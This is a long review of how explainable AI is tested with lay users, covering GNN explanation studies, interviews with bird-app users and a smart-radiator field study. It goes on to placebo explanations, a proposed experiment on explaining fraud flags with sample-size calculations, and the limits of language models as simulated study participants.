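In *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025), which uses a language model to explain GNNs, the paper's own authors acted as domain experts and rated explanations of ten predictions. They weren't told which method had produced each explanation, which guards against favouritism. But people who have worked on a method know what its explanations are meant to convey, unlike a newcomer. High ratings from any group would also be weak evidence of understanding, because people's ratings tracked their accuracy poorly in the Ms. Pacman test.

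### Experts first, or the public too

One defence of these samples is that lay people are not the intended audience. *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* puts AI experts and domain experts first. Its secondary groups are managers who decide on funding or adoption, and go-betweens such as data scientists. Its main example is drug discovery, where if an explanation attributes a drug's effect to an absurd chemical bond, a medical specialist can spot the error and tell the AI experts, who can then repair the network.

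The choice is sound for this purpose. Developers can use explanations to examine a network's errors, while a patient has no use for a subgraph of candidate molecules. In one demonstration in *InteractiveGNNExplainer* (2025), the network misclassifies a theory paper as "Neural Networks", and the tool shows that it has made the same mistake with three of the paper's four neighbours. Deleting the link to one neighbour then shows how much the error depends on it. Domain experts also have different needs from the public. When specialists tried DrugExplorer, which explains a GNN's suggestions of new uses for existing drugs, they asked for more detail and did not find its simplified summaries useful.

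The choice fits many other uses badly. According to *LinkSAGE* (2024), which describes a GNN for matching people to jobs, industry uses GNNs mainly in recommender systems, with Pinterest as a pioneer. These systems serve the public. Liu and colleagues open their paper with an online shopper who wants to know the reason for a fraud warning, but their test used citation graphs. The prototypes in *Design Requirements* also concern ordinary people, since they explain a GNN that predicts hardship scores for Chicago neighbourhoods, from 1 for Near North Side to 98 for Riverdale, partly from the neighbourhoods next to them. Riverdale residents would have good reason to ask how their score was predicted, but they belong to none of the four groups of users.

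In the February 2026 conference tutorial *GNN Explainers 2.0*, Khan, Ke and colleagues criticise existing methods for presenting numerical scores instead of structures that users recognise. They want explanations that policymakers, end users and other non-technical people can question in ordinary language. They also acknowledge that researchers do not yet know what makes an explanation acceptable to users or how explanations affect what users do.

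Fraud detection is the hardest case for both sides. An investigator needs to see the whole chain of accounts. Showing the same chain to the owner of a flagged account could compromise other customers' privacy and teach fraudsters which links to avoid. But the owner loses access to the money, and may be the only one who knows that the phone linking the account to a suspicious one was second-hand. Telling the owner only that the two accounts share a device would protect the other customers and still give an innocent owner something to contest. This explanation would be less complete than the investigator's, so a test on investigators could not establish whether it works. Job recommendations have less need for secrecy than fraud detection, and higher stakes than picture recommendations. *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that most of the leading models it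 compared were slightly biased against candidates and companies in rural areas.

Putting experts first is therefore reasonable for scientific uses, but it does not justify the lack of lay studies for systems that sort job-seekers and bank customers. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that gave lay participants an explanation of a GNN and then a test with right answers, although it could have missed one. In a simple test using the four accounts, participants could identify which link's removal would clear account A.

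Some research comes closer to the public but does not test whether the public understands the explanations. Lu and colleagues built their teaching tool for non-experts and tried it with students and teaching assistants, but it teaches how GNNs work in general, which would not tell an account's owner why the network flagged that account. For *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations* (2023), researchers interviewed people with different stakes in job recommendation about explanations from a GNN that scored each match separately for the candidate and the company. They chose explanations that seemed sensible so that the interviews would focus on presentation rather than the general quality of the model's explanations. Researchers in the same programme later built a more accurate GNN on a recruitment agency's data. It can separate the reasons for a match from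 the reasons against, which a rejected candidate might well want to see, but the researchers left evaluating its explanations to future work.

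## Interviews and observation of people using AI in daily life

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers paid participants to work through every item and showed them explanations whether or not they wanted them. In daily life, people can ignore an explanation, and many products don't offer one. Interviews and field studies can show whether ordinary people want explanations, and what for.

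Few qualitative user studies of explainable AI involve lay people. In *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024) broke down the 220 user studies counted in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*. They found that 110 of the 126 purely quantitative studies targeted lay users, but only six of the 27 purely qualitative ones did. Another two of the 27 mixed lay users with technology experts. Those eight qualitative studies had a median of 11 participants.

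### Twenty users of a bird app

The Merlin interviews by Kim and colleagues are a rare study of a deep network that people already use by choice. The app identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. The researchers recruited through online birdwatching and conservation groups and through Twitter, then chose participants whose knowledge varied widely. All but one used the app at least once a week.

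| Knowledge of birds | Little knowledge of AI | Some knowledge of AI | Works with or studies AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Knows most local birds | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Very experienced | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Two of the seven people in the first column did not know that Merlin uses AI.

Each interview lasted about an hour. Participants first went through ten categories of question about the app, such as what data it had learned from, why it had given a particular answer, and what change to a photo would lead to a different one. They marked the questions they could already answer and those they were curious about, and they were curious about nearly all of them.

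Participants seemed less curious when interviewers asked how much effort they would make to learn more. Ten said they would not make much effort, though some would listen to a podcast or read documentation if it was easy to find. Those willing to do more either worked with AI or were unusually keen on birds. One beginner preferred to know nothing about how the app worked, to avoid "ruin[ing] the mystique". Three others became more curious during the interview, and Kim and colleagues infer that they had not been very curious while using the app.

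A survey that asked only the first question would have greatly overstated the demand for explanations. *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025) may have overstated it in this way. Its participants reported a generally high demand for explanations of all 14 systems they were shown, and those with little affinity for technology wanted explanations of ordinary software as much as of AI. Their answers may reflect a general wish to understand computers, and ticking a box takes little effort.

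All 20 users of Merlin, a bird-identification app, wanted information that would help them use it. Eight wanted to see a confidence level for an answer, and six wanted a general idea of what the app could and could not do. One wanted it to mark where in a recording it had detected each species, because several birds often sing at once. Four had already tested the app themselves by trying to fool it with other sounds, such as their own bird impressions. Two had cut a recording short or removed the location to see whether the answer changed, which is a counterfactual test that needs no explanation method.

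### Four mock-ups and what people would do with them

Kim and colleagues then showed participants three real identifications by Merlin. One was correct, one was a mistake that an experienced birder could make, and one was a mistake that no person would make. Each came with the four mock-up explanations.

| Mock-up | What participants liked | What they criticised |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Some could read it at a glance and see why the app had gone wrong | Ten found it too coarse or uninformative, often because it just highlighted the bird |
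| Similar training photos | Easy to understand, and users could make their own comparison | Eight found them uninformative, partly because Merlin already shows photos of each species |
| Named concepts with scores | Close to the way birders describe birds | Labels such as "long beak" were too general, and four people found the format overwhelming |
| Prototypes (matching parts of the bird) | The favourite of 14 people | Cluttered on a small screen, and some marked unhelpful parts such as feet |

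The heatmap's usefulness depended on knowing birds. Merlin had misidentified a marsh wren as a house wren. One participant, a very experienced birder and AI specialist, noticed that the map did not highlight the bird's white eyebrow, which a house wren lacks. A beginner would not know that the eyebrow mattered, so they would learn much less from the same map.

Participants mentioned four uses for explanations. Fourteen wanted to learn to identify birds themselves, seven wanted to decide when to believe the app, and four wanted to give it better photos or recordings. Three, all of whom worked with AI, wanted to send corrections to the developers. Kim and colleagues call people's wish to work better with the app their most surprising finding, though learning about birds came up far more often than taking better photos. The paper's title, *Help Me Help the AI*, refers to that wish. The counts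 cover only what 20 hand-picked people mentioned, so they can't establish how common each use is among Merlin's users.

One participant who wanted to take better photos already avoided blurred ones, chose side views of the bird and sometimes raised the contrast before uploading. Another complained that neither heatmaps nor similar photos gave any hint about what to do differently next time.

An unfaithful explanation does more harm to people who want to learn from it. Participants knew that Merlin might rely on different features from those an expert birder uses, but this did not worry them much. One feared that a convincing explanation of a wrong answer would teach beginners something false. Another pointed out that the mistake could spread if Merlin learned from records that its users had supplied or checked. Only participants who already knew about XAI asked whether the explanations would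 reflect how the app identified birds. Developers therefore cannot rely on lay users to ask for faithful explanations.

### When people would rather not have an explanation

*Explainable AI for Daily Scenarios from End-Users’ Perspective*, a Georgia Tech study that Lingqing Wang presented at a conference in April 2025, looked at everyday uses of AI more generally than the Merlin research, whose participants had a hobby that made them care about the answer. It found that people do not naturally accept explanations in daily life. When they did want an explanation, they imagined one that suited their situation, helped them adopt and adapt to a system, and took account of the values of everyone affected. The study treats ignoring explanations as a choice that designers should support, and discusses other ways to help people cope with ambiguity in AI.

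The research institute AI-ALOE puts the sample at 87 people, but this number and the findings AI-ALOE lists match *“Good” XAI Design*, another study from the same lab. Participants in that study judged explanations in everyday scenarios and valued comprehensibility most. According to AI-ALOE's summary, contrastive explanations, which give the reason for one answer over another, often had negative effects, although XAI researchers commonly recommend them.

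Professionals may feel differently about contrastive explanations. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), a participant who had used heatmaps on radiology images complained that they did not show why the AI had chosen one diagnosis over another. A highlight over the base of the lungs did not explain why the AI had diagnosed collapsed lung tissue rather than fluid around the lung. Someone choosing between diagnoses needs that comparison more than someone choosing a film.

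The stakes probably also affect what lay people want. *Invisible Users* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2023) studied what 32 lay people required from explanations for critical decisions in fields such as healthcare and finance. People who are indifferent to explanations of a bird app or a thermostat may still want one when they are refused a loan.

### Seven weeks with a smart radiator

McAreavey and colleagues observed how people treat explanations at home. In early 2023, they fitted a smart radiator valve in ten households in London and south-west England, with 18 participants. An app called Squid set the temperature according to the price of energy. Its model was a straight line, which started as

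target temperature in °C = 22 − 0.245 × price in pence per kilowatt-hour

The target was about 19.6 °C at 10 pence and about 14.7 °C at 30 pence. Whenever someone changed the temperature by hand, the app adjusted the line to fit that choice. It kept separate lines for different times, such as weekday mornings and weekends.

The researchers took this simple kind of model from an earlier thermostat study, but they note that people's response to it is also relevant to complex models. If lay people cannot understand a line defined by two numbers, they are unlikely to do much better with a neural network and a post-hoc explanation.

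After up to three weeks of normal use, participants rated how much they had used six parts of the app. Couples could answer together, which gave 13 sets of ratings.

| Part of the app | What people could do there | Average rating (6 = most used) |
|---|---|---|
| Main panel | Set the temperature, switch modes | 6.00 |
| Schedule | Edit the weekly schedule | 4.08 |
| Learned preferences, shown as a line and a gauge | Reset what the app had learned | 3.15 |
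| Prices and planned temperatures | Read only | 2.31 |
| Log of changes | Read only | 2.15 |
| Four charts of the model | Read only | 1.46 |

The most detailed explanation was the least used. It was also the hardest to find, because people reached it through a link on another page, so its low rating partly reflects the layout. Participants gave other reasons in interviews. One said that "four graphs for a radiator" were too many for a device meant to make life easier. Another compared the app with a robot vacuum cleaner, whose full dustbin shows that it works. A third saw no point in information that did not lead to an action, and a fourth did not want to know how the system worked as long as the room was comfortable.

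Participants used the log more when something might be wrong. For the last four weeks, the researchers staged attacks on the app by feeding it false temperature choices or false prices, and asked participants to watch for them. The log went from the second-least used part of the app to the second-most used, behind the main panel. The four charts remained the least used. One participant became suspicious when the target fell to 15 °C, but she saw from the line that 15 °C was normal at about 30 pence and correctly decided that this was not an attack. She was doing forward simulation in a real home, though she had been told to look for attacks.

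Other people drew wrong conclusions from the same page. One participant treated a gauge in the red zone as a sign of an attack, although unusual choices by the household could also put it there.

The participants were not typical of the public. They included several academics, an engineer and two chief executives, because the researchers had failed to recruit enough people from social housing. The participants also knew they were not actually paying the prices shown in the app, and some forgot about those prices, so they had less reason to study a chart of price against temperature.

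McAreavey and colleagues could not count how often people opened each page because they had accidentally contaminated the records of page visits. The Merlin app had no such explanations to open, so the interviews about it could not provide a figure either. For a film recommender or a driver-assistance system, the figure could come from the company's own usage logs.

In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, a study of self-driving cars, Shen, Jiang and colleagues note that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations, such as more trust, but had paid little attention to when people need them. Their study is an experiment on which driving situations call for an explanation, so it measures what people say they need, not what they look at on the road.

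### Where interviews and experiments disagree

Interviews are good for finding words and graphics that people misunderstand. Squid's gauge showed "price sensitivity", and one man rejected his low score because he saw himself as someone who looks for special offers. Two people thought the shaded band, which marked the model's uncertainty, was their own comfort zone. An experiment with right and wrong answers could have detected these misunderstandings, but probably not their causes.

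Interviews cannot show that an explanation improved anyone's understanding. Kim and colleagues asked how much each explanation helped people understand Merlin's reasoning, but the explanations were mock-ups, so no answer could be right or wrong. In the heating study, researchers could at least compare what people said with how the model worked. None of the participants seemed to misunderstand what the app was learning, whereas several people in the earlier thermostat study thought the system learned temperatures by time of day. But Squid's users also had half an hour of training, and the two studies differed in other ways, so the charts may not explain the difference.

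People can also prefer explanations that mislead them. Most Merlin users liked prototypes best, yet in the HIVE experiments, people shown real prototype explanations believed more than half of the wrong predictions. The mock-ups shown to Merlin users may have looked more sensible than a real model's matches would. People may also like prototypes because they resemble how birders teach each other, and that familiarity could make a wrong answer more convincing.

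Experiments can exaggerate the benefit of explanations by making people look at them. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy from 60% to 70% among those who read it. If only one user in ten opens it, average accuracy rises to 61%. The gain could be larger if people open explanations mainly when in doubt, as Squid's users did with the log.

People may not read an explanation even when it is on the screen. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), professionals tried a prototype that gave reasons for its advice. Eleven of those who engaged with the reasons found them useful, but a few participants never noticed them, and three complained of too much information.

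Laboratory tasks can also make people seem less capable than they are. Kim and colleagues point out that experimenters usually decide in advance what an explanation is for, such as deciding whether to accept an answer. HIVE hid the species names and showed people one photo at a time, whereas a Merlin user sees the name and reference photos, can listen for the song, and can take another picture when the bird turns round.

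## How to design a study for ordinary users

Researchers designing a study for ordinary users should start from a decision those users face, then ask which explanation could improve it. Merlin's users wanted to get better at identifying birds, and the households with smart radiators wanted a comfortable room. Most experiments on complex models instead give participants tasks such as predicting what label a classifier will give a photo.

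### How much an explanation could help

Decision theory can make this starting point precise, as Jessica Hullman explains in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about a paper she wrote with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun. A decision problem consists of the actions a person can take, the uncertain facts that determine which action is best, the information available at the time, and a rule for scoring the result. For instance, someone who has been refused a loan has to decide whether to put effort into changing the application without knowing whether the change would be enough.

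Hullman recommends two calculations before testing an explanation on anyone. The first compares an ideal decision-maker who knows the details of each case with one who knows only how often each outcome occurs. If 90% of appeals against a bank's decisions succeed, for example, someone who always appeals will be right 90% of the time, so an explanation can raise accuracy by at most ten percentage points. The second takes the decisions people make unaided and measures how much an ideal decision-maker could improve on them by also using the details of the case. If the gain is small, people are already using most of the available information.

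If both figures are large, the next step is to run a randomised experiment and compare its result with the largest improvement an explanation could have produced. Many experiments have found little or no benefit from explanations, and without these calculations it is hard to tell whether the explanation failed or the task left no room for improvement.

The scoring rule can miss things that matter to people. A commenter on Hullman's post imagined an AI counsellor that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the counsellor explains that the department mistreats women, she might enrol out of indignation, and the scoring rule would count this as a worse decision. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover such cases. A bank may also owe a customer a reason for freezing an account even if the reason doesn't improve any decision, but the bank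 still needs to know whether customers understand the reason.

### Checking the explanation before recruiting

Researchers should check that explanations are faithful to the model before recruiting participants. Otherwise, when participants predict the model badly, researchers cannot tell whether they misunderstood a faithful explanation or correctly understood an unfaithful one. Similarly, Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, propose mostly computational checks for the method that generates an explanation, and user studies for how the explanation is conveyed to people in a particular setting.

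Functional evaluation has other advantages, several of which Nauta and colleagues collect from earlier work. It costs less than a user study, and it can be used when a method is not yet ready for users or a study would be unethical. Small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, too many to test on people. Testing even 20 versions with 74 participants each would take 1,480 people. Early user studies can also lead researchers to abandon a promising idea, because people tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations over ones that better reflect the network.

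The last objection applies strongly to rating surveys, such as the one in which volunteers picked the words that made a film review negative. It applies less to tests with right answers, because an explanation that matches people's expectations but misdescribes the network should lead them to make wrong predictions.

Researchers can use computed scores in early screening to rule out explanations that misdescribe the model. In the tests with huskies, leaves and foxes, however, the scores could not be used to tell which of the remaining explanations was most helpful. Researchers should also report how many explanations fail this screening. If four in ten fail, a study that shows participants only the other six will overstate how well the method would work in a real product.

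### A placebo about retirement benefits

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested placebo explanations, which contain no information about the model, in an experiment on Social Security, the US state pension. People can choose when to start claiming it, and those who start later get higher monthly payments for fewer years. Nearly all of the 189 participants, recruited through Prolific, knew little about the subject. They tried to choose the best claiming age for invented people, given each person's marital status, age, lifespan and basic benefit. The correct answers came from an online calculator.

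Each participant practised on ten scenarios and saw the best ages to claim benefits after each one. One group of 63 got no explanation. A second group got placebo explanations, such as that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run for a single person with a long life ahead, which they could already tell from the answer. The third group read that this person had a long lifespan and so should claim later to get higher monthly payments, a rule they could apply to the next case. All three groups then did ten new scenarios without explanations, and earned more for more accurate answers.

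| Group | Average error in practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 years | 2.87 years |
| Placebo | 3.36 years | 3.05 years |
| Real explanation | 2.95 years | 2.52 years |

People who had read real explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than the placebo group (p = 0.0025), but the difference from the group without explanations was not significant (p = 0.073). The placebo and no-explanation groups performed about equally well. Satisfaction ratings for the AI agent that gave placebos and the one that gave real explanations were within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the difference in test errors.

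A study with a placebo group still needs a no-explanation group, because a useful explanation should do better than both. The placebo group did slightly worse than people who got no explanation, so it was easier to beat.

The effect of placebo explanations varies between studies, so researchers need to measure it in each one instead of assuming its size. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), an earlier paper from the same research, sets out to show that most explanations raise satisfaction compared with none, unless they are obviously false. In the Social Security experiment, however, the placebo group was not significantly more satisfied with the practice session than the group without explanations. Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment by Eiband and others in which placebos raised trust in a healthy-eating recommender as much as real explanations did, and one by Nourani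 and others in which meaningful and meaningless heatmaps had different effects on confidence.

The Social Security results also show why researchers should preregister, meaning they publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Shymanski and colleagues measured performance by the size of people's errors and by the bonus they earned. Real explanations did significantly better than no explanation on the bonus (p = 0.036) but not on the errors, although both measures came from the same answers. Researchers who picked their main measure after seeing these results could conclude either that explanations helped or that they had no significant effect.

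The experiment provides limited evidence about complex models because its explanations taught a rule about pensions rather than how a neural network works. The researchers wrote these explanations themselves.

### Three proposals for better research

In their review, Pičulin and colleagues found that most user studies lacked a baseline or placebo. They want higher standards for user studies, more recognition from the AI community for good ones, and less reliance on functional evaluation. They argue that explainable AI exists to meet society's needs, and that only tests on people can assess whether it does.

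Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, think the problem starts earlier, because researchers develop methods before deciding what an explanation is for. They used a language model to classify 617 recent conference papers and found that 77% proposed a new method, 11% formally defined their goal, and 11% included a user study. The share with user studies is well below the one in five that Nauta and colleagues found in earlier papers, but it is a rough estimate, because Moshkovitz and colleagues agreed with only 88% of the 25 language model answers they checked by hand.

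They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Only four had evaluated their explanations with a user study, while 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality and 15 had difficulty explaining results to end users.

Their remedy is a checklist for new papers. A paper should define its goal precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, test whether the explanation is faithful to the model, name a real use for the explanation, and test it with people in that use. Suraj Srinivas, a co-author, writes that a paper need not meet every point and that the team's own papers don't always do so. He makes an exception for refutable claims, and suggests considering whether to remove any claim that is hard to refute by experiment.

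The two proposals differ most over computed scores. Moshkovitz and colleagues would keep them if researchers first showed that a score predicts how well people do a particular task. For example, a score that predicted how often account owners contest the right link could replace some user studies of that task, though Moshkovitz and colleagues say it could not replace them fully. This is a sensible goal, but validating a score takes many user studies, and hardly any exist for GNNs and lay users. In the short run, Pičulin and colleagues have the stronger case in calling for more and better studies.

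Moshkovitz and colleagues also argue that work on the foundations of explainable AI should not wait, even though deep learning's methods came before its theory. They say explainable AI lacks the clear sign of progress that deep learning had in its models' rising accuracy. A prediction test with suitable control groups could provide one.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give more specific advice on what to measure, but only for RL. They recommend measuring what people do, because opinions cannot show whether an explanation serves its purpose. They distinguish debugging, where people examine an agent's decisions, from teamwork, where people act alongside the agent.

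| Measure | Purpose | What participants do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Debugging | Predict the agent's next move or moves | Can be easy to guess, and one move explains little of a long task |
| Goal | Debugging | Pick the agent's goal from a list | Researchers must train several agents with different rewards |
| Sub-goal | Debugging | Predict what the agent will try to achieve over the next few moves | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
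| Counterfactual | Debugging | Find a change that would make the agent act differently | Some explanations give the answer away |
| Task completion | Teamwork | Do a job with the agent | People may succeed without the explanation |
| Conflict | Teamwork | Work alongside the agent while researchers count clashes | Hard to measure |
| Time taken | Both | Answer a question or finish a job | Very noisy |

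Towers later used the goal measure with Ms. Pacman. The teamwork measures suit ordinary users better, since someone who owns a home robot needs to work alongside it more often than diagnose it. In an example from Gyevnar and Towers, a person controls a villager in a small game and an agent controls a soldier. If the person learns from an explanation that the soldier is about to cross a bridge to meet an approaching skeleton, they can move closer and keep farming under the soldier's protection. If such explanations work, the final score should rise.

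A study for ordinary users would still collect ratings, because people's beliefs about an explanation ought to match how well it works. Someone who is confident and wrong may be worse off than someone who saw no explanation.

### Testing the owners of flagged accounts

One study can combine these recommendations by testing the hardest case for lay users, a GNN that flags accounts for fraud. Suppose a bank's GNN has flagged an account because of the devices it shares with other accounts. If the owner can prove that a phone was second-hand, the bank will remove that link from the graph. The owner has to decide which link to contest.

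Participants see a flagged bank account and the accounts around it, then say whether removing one highlighted link would lift the flag. The researchers find the right answer by running the model without that link. Participants can score well on photos of everyday objects just by knowing what the photos show, but knowing whether the account's owner is really a fraudster doesn't help them here.

The accounts come from an artificial graph, which protects real customers and lets the researchers publish everything. Each participant answers ten questions from a larger pool, so the result doesn't depend on a few odd cases. The right answer is "yes" for five of the ten, so anyone who always gives the same answer scores 50%.

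The researchers also need to make sure that people can't score well by using a shortcut. GNNExplainer's subgraph shows links that are enough to produce the flag, and people may assume that removing any of them would lift it. That is wrong if suspicion can also reach the account by another route. The study could ask six questions about links inside the subgraph, with "yes" the right answer to four, and four questions about links outside it, with "yes" the right answer to one. Someone who always answers "yes" for links inside and "no" for links outside would get seven of the ten right, so only an average clearly above 70% would suggest that people had understood more than which links the picture highlights.

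Before recruiting participants, the researchers remove each link in turn and check that removing links in the subgraph usually changes the network's output more than removing links outside it. They also compare every written explanation with the subgraph, because a language model may add reasons that are not in the subgraph, as happened with the basketball player in *GraphXAIN*.

The participants are people who have had an account frozen or a payment blocked and have never worked in machine learning or fraud detection. Customers whose accounts the bank has just flagged would be closer to the real users, but some would be fraudsters trying to learn which links to avoid. The researchers record participants' education and knowledge of AI, then randomly assign them to four groups.

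| Arm | What participants see besides the account and its neighbours |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing more |
| Placebo | Every link highlighted, with a caption saying that the system examined the account and its links and found a pattern it associates with fraud |
| Subgraph | Only GNNExplainer's links highlighted |
| Subgraph with text | The same links, with a sentence that traces the route from the account through its neighbours |

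The placebo is true but gives people no new information. Highlighting links at random would be a worse choice because it would mislead people, and Shymanski and colleagues treat misleading explanations as a separate category. The placebo has a caption and the plain subgraph does not, so the fairest comparison is between the placebo and the subgraph with text. A fifth arm with a placebo picture and no caption would give the plain subgraph a matching control, but it would need more participants.

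### How many people the study needs

Suppose that people without an explanation are right 50% of the time and the researchers want to detect an improvement to 60%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it does. The number of independent answers needed in each arm is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

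The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The next bracket measures how much right-or-wrong answers vary by chance, and the formula divides by the square of the difference.

Ten answers from one person are not independent, because someone who understands the task tends to get several right. Researchers must therefore multiply *n*, the number of answers needed per arm if all were independent, by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per person and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With ten answers per person and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. They then need about 732 answers per arm, which takes 74 people per arm, or 296 across four arms.

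The total is sensitive to these assumptions. The study has three main comparisons: a placebo explanation against no explanation, a subgraph against the placebo, and a subgraph with text against a subgraph alone. A simple correction for testing three hypotheses lowers the significance threshold for each from 5% to about 1.7%.

| Assumptions | People per arm | Total |
|---|---|---|
| As above, with no correction | 74 | 296 |
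| Correction for three comparisons | 98 | 392 |
| Correlation of 0.3 instead of 0.1, with no correction | 143 | 572 |
| Improvement to 55% instead of 60%, with no correction | 297 | 1,188 |

A small pilot can give a rough estimate of the correlation and of how well people do without an explanation. Asking each person more questions has limited benefit. With 20 questions each instead of ten, the first version would still need 56 people per arm, and they would be more tired.

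The researchers preregister the three comparisons, the share of correct predictions as the main measure, and the rules for excluding careless participants. They also ask participants how confident they are in each answer, how well they think they understand the flag, and which link they would contest. Afterwards the researchers publish the graph, the trained network, the explanations, the questions and the anonymous answers. Without the trained network, another team could not check the right answers or test a new explanation on the same cases.

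### What the results would mean

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| All four arms score about 50% | Nobody learned which links matter, or the task was too hard |
| Placebo and both real explanations beat no explanation by the same amount | Having something to read made people more careful, and the content added nothing |
| Subgraph beats both controls, and text adds nothing | People can read the picture, so the bank can leave out the text |
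| Only the subgraph with text beats both controls | Lay people need the route in words |
| Subgraph with text does worse than the subgraph | The text distracts people or misleads them |
| Placebo does worse than no explanation | Empty explanations do harm, and beating the placebo proves little |
| Ratings rise but accuracy does not | The explanation persuades people without informing them |

A study that finds no difference may have missed a real one. With 74 people per arm, two arms with the same observed accuracy could still truly differ by about seven points in either direction. To claim that an explanation has no useful effect, researchers would have to state in advance the smallest difference that would matter, then show that the true difference is probably smaller. Shymanski and colleagues did this when they found their placebo equivalent to no explanation.

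If participants in all the arms score about 50%, a small extra group of GNN specialists could help interpret the result. If the specialists do well with the subgraph, the explanation contains the necessary information, but lay people need it in another form. If the specialists also fail, the problem is in the explanation or the questions.

Even a clear success would show only that people can use the explanation while looking at it, for artificial accounts and with no money at stake. To find out whether it helps in practice, the bank would have to give it to a random selection of flagged customers, then compare how many innocent customers with and without it get their accounts back, and how quickly. It would also have to check that the explanation doesn't help fraudsters.

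### Changing the protocol for a learned agent

The same design can work for an RL agent such as a delivery robot in a shared building. The user decides whether to stop the robot or let it continue. Participants watch it approach a junction and predict which corridor it will enter, and the researchers then let it continue to find out. The choice of corridor is a sub-goal that everyone can see, so there is no dispute about how to define it. If the robot's behaviour involves chance, the researchers run each situation many times and use only those in which it usually enters the same corridor.

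Here, the four arms are no explanation, a placebo, selected clips of earlier journeys, and the same clips with text. People in the first two arms should watch ordinary recordings for as long as the others watch selected clips, because people can learn about an agent just by watching it. Gyevnar and Towers suggest that a control group could also read a plain description of the agent's next action, but in this study that would reveal the answer.

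The study should include several separately trained robots, because an explanation may happen to suit one robot's behavior. In a second stage, participants could carry parcels in the same building as a robot while researchers count completed deliveries and blocked corridors. Gyevnar and Towers accept simple grid worlds as a necessary first step but want researchers to move on to settings closer to real use.

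### Language models as participants

Recruiting 296 people costs money, so some researchers use a language model to create simulated or "silicon" participants instead. Usually the model gets a description of a person and answers the study's questions as that person.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites large replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Many questions about explanations concern interactions. Over-reliance, for example, depends on whether an explanation has a different effect when the model is wrong.

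False positives are a more serious problem. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), simulated participants produced significant results for up to 83% of effects that were not significant with people, depending on the model. Simulated and human effect sizes correlated at roughly 0.85 in one set of studies and 0.5 in another, but the simulations overestimated the human effects. Studies of explanations often find no benefit, so simulated participants could make useless explanations look helpful.

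More detail about each person may not solve this. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 preregistered studies of "digital twins", which are language models given extensive information about one person. The twins' answers were 75% accurate but correlated with the real person's at only about 0.2, and were no more accurate than simulations based on demographic details alone. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) reports that simulated answers also depend on the model, the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who completed tasks with an AI agent, and calls the simulated users unreliable proxies.

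Some researchers already use simulated readers to test explanations. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 stand in for non-experts in five experiments, with 2,730 judgments in total. The same two models had written the explanations from SHAP values for forecasts of a household's electricity use. The explanations raised the simulated readers' confidence, as did a placebo text, but did not improve their accuracy in any experiment.

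These findings resemble those from human studies, but they are weak evidence about people. In the first experiment, the simulated readers judged whether a forecast's error was small, medium, large or very large. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the forecasting model's accuracy figures, and 39.2% when a text was added. Both scores are poor, since the correct answer was "medium" for 29 of the 60 forecasts and always choosing it would have scored 48%. A language model can also read a table of SHAP values, so a text that restates the table offers it little. Lukassen and colleagues justify such texts by saying that the intended readers typically lack the statistical knowledge to use the table, so a lay reader might gain something from the text that a simulated reader could not.

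Simulated participants are more useful for preparing a study. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models as the users in prediction tests of concept explanations. It says that these models do not replace people but can give approximate answers on a much larger scale, and it cites earlier work in which simulated and human studies tended to reach similar conclusions. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), a language model creates 50 simulated people from a description of a population, and researchers use their answers to revise a study before real people take it. For the fraud protocol, a group like this could reveal that the question about removing a link is ambiguous. Its scores should not determine how many people to recruit, because simulated effects tend to be too large, which would make the study too small.
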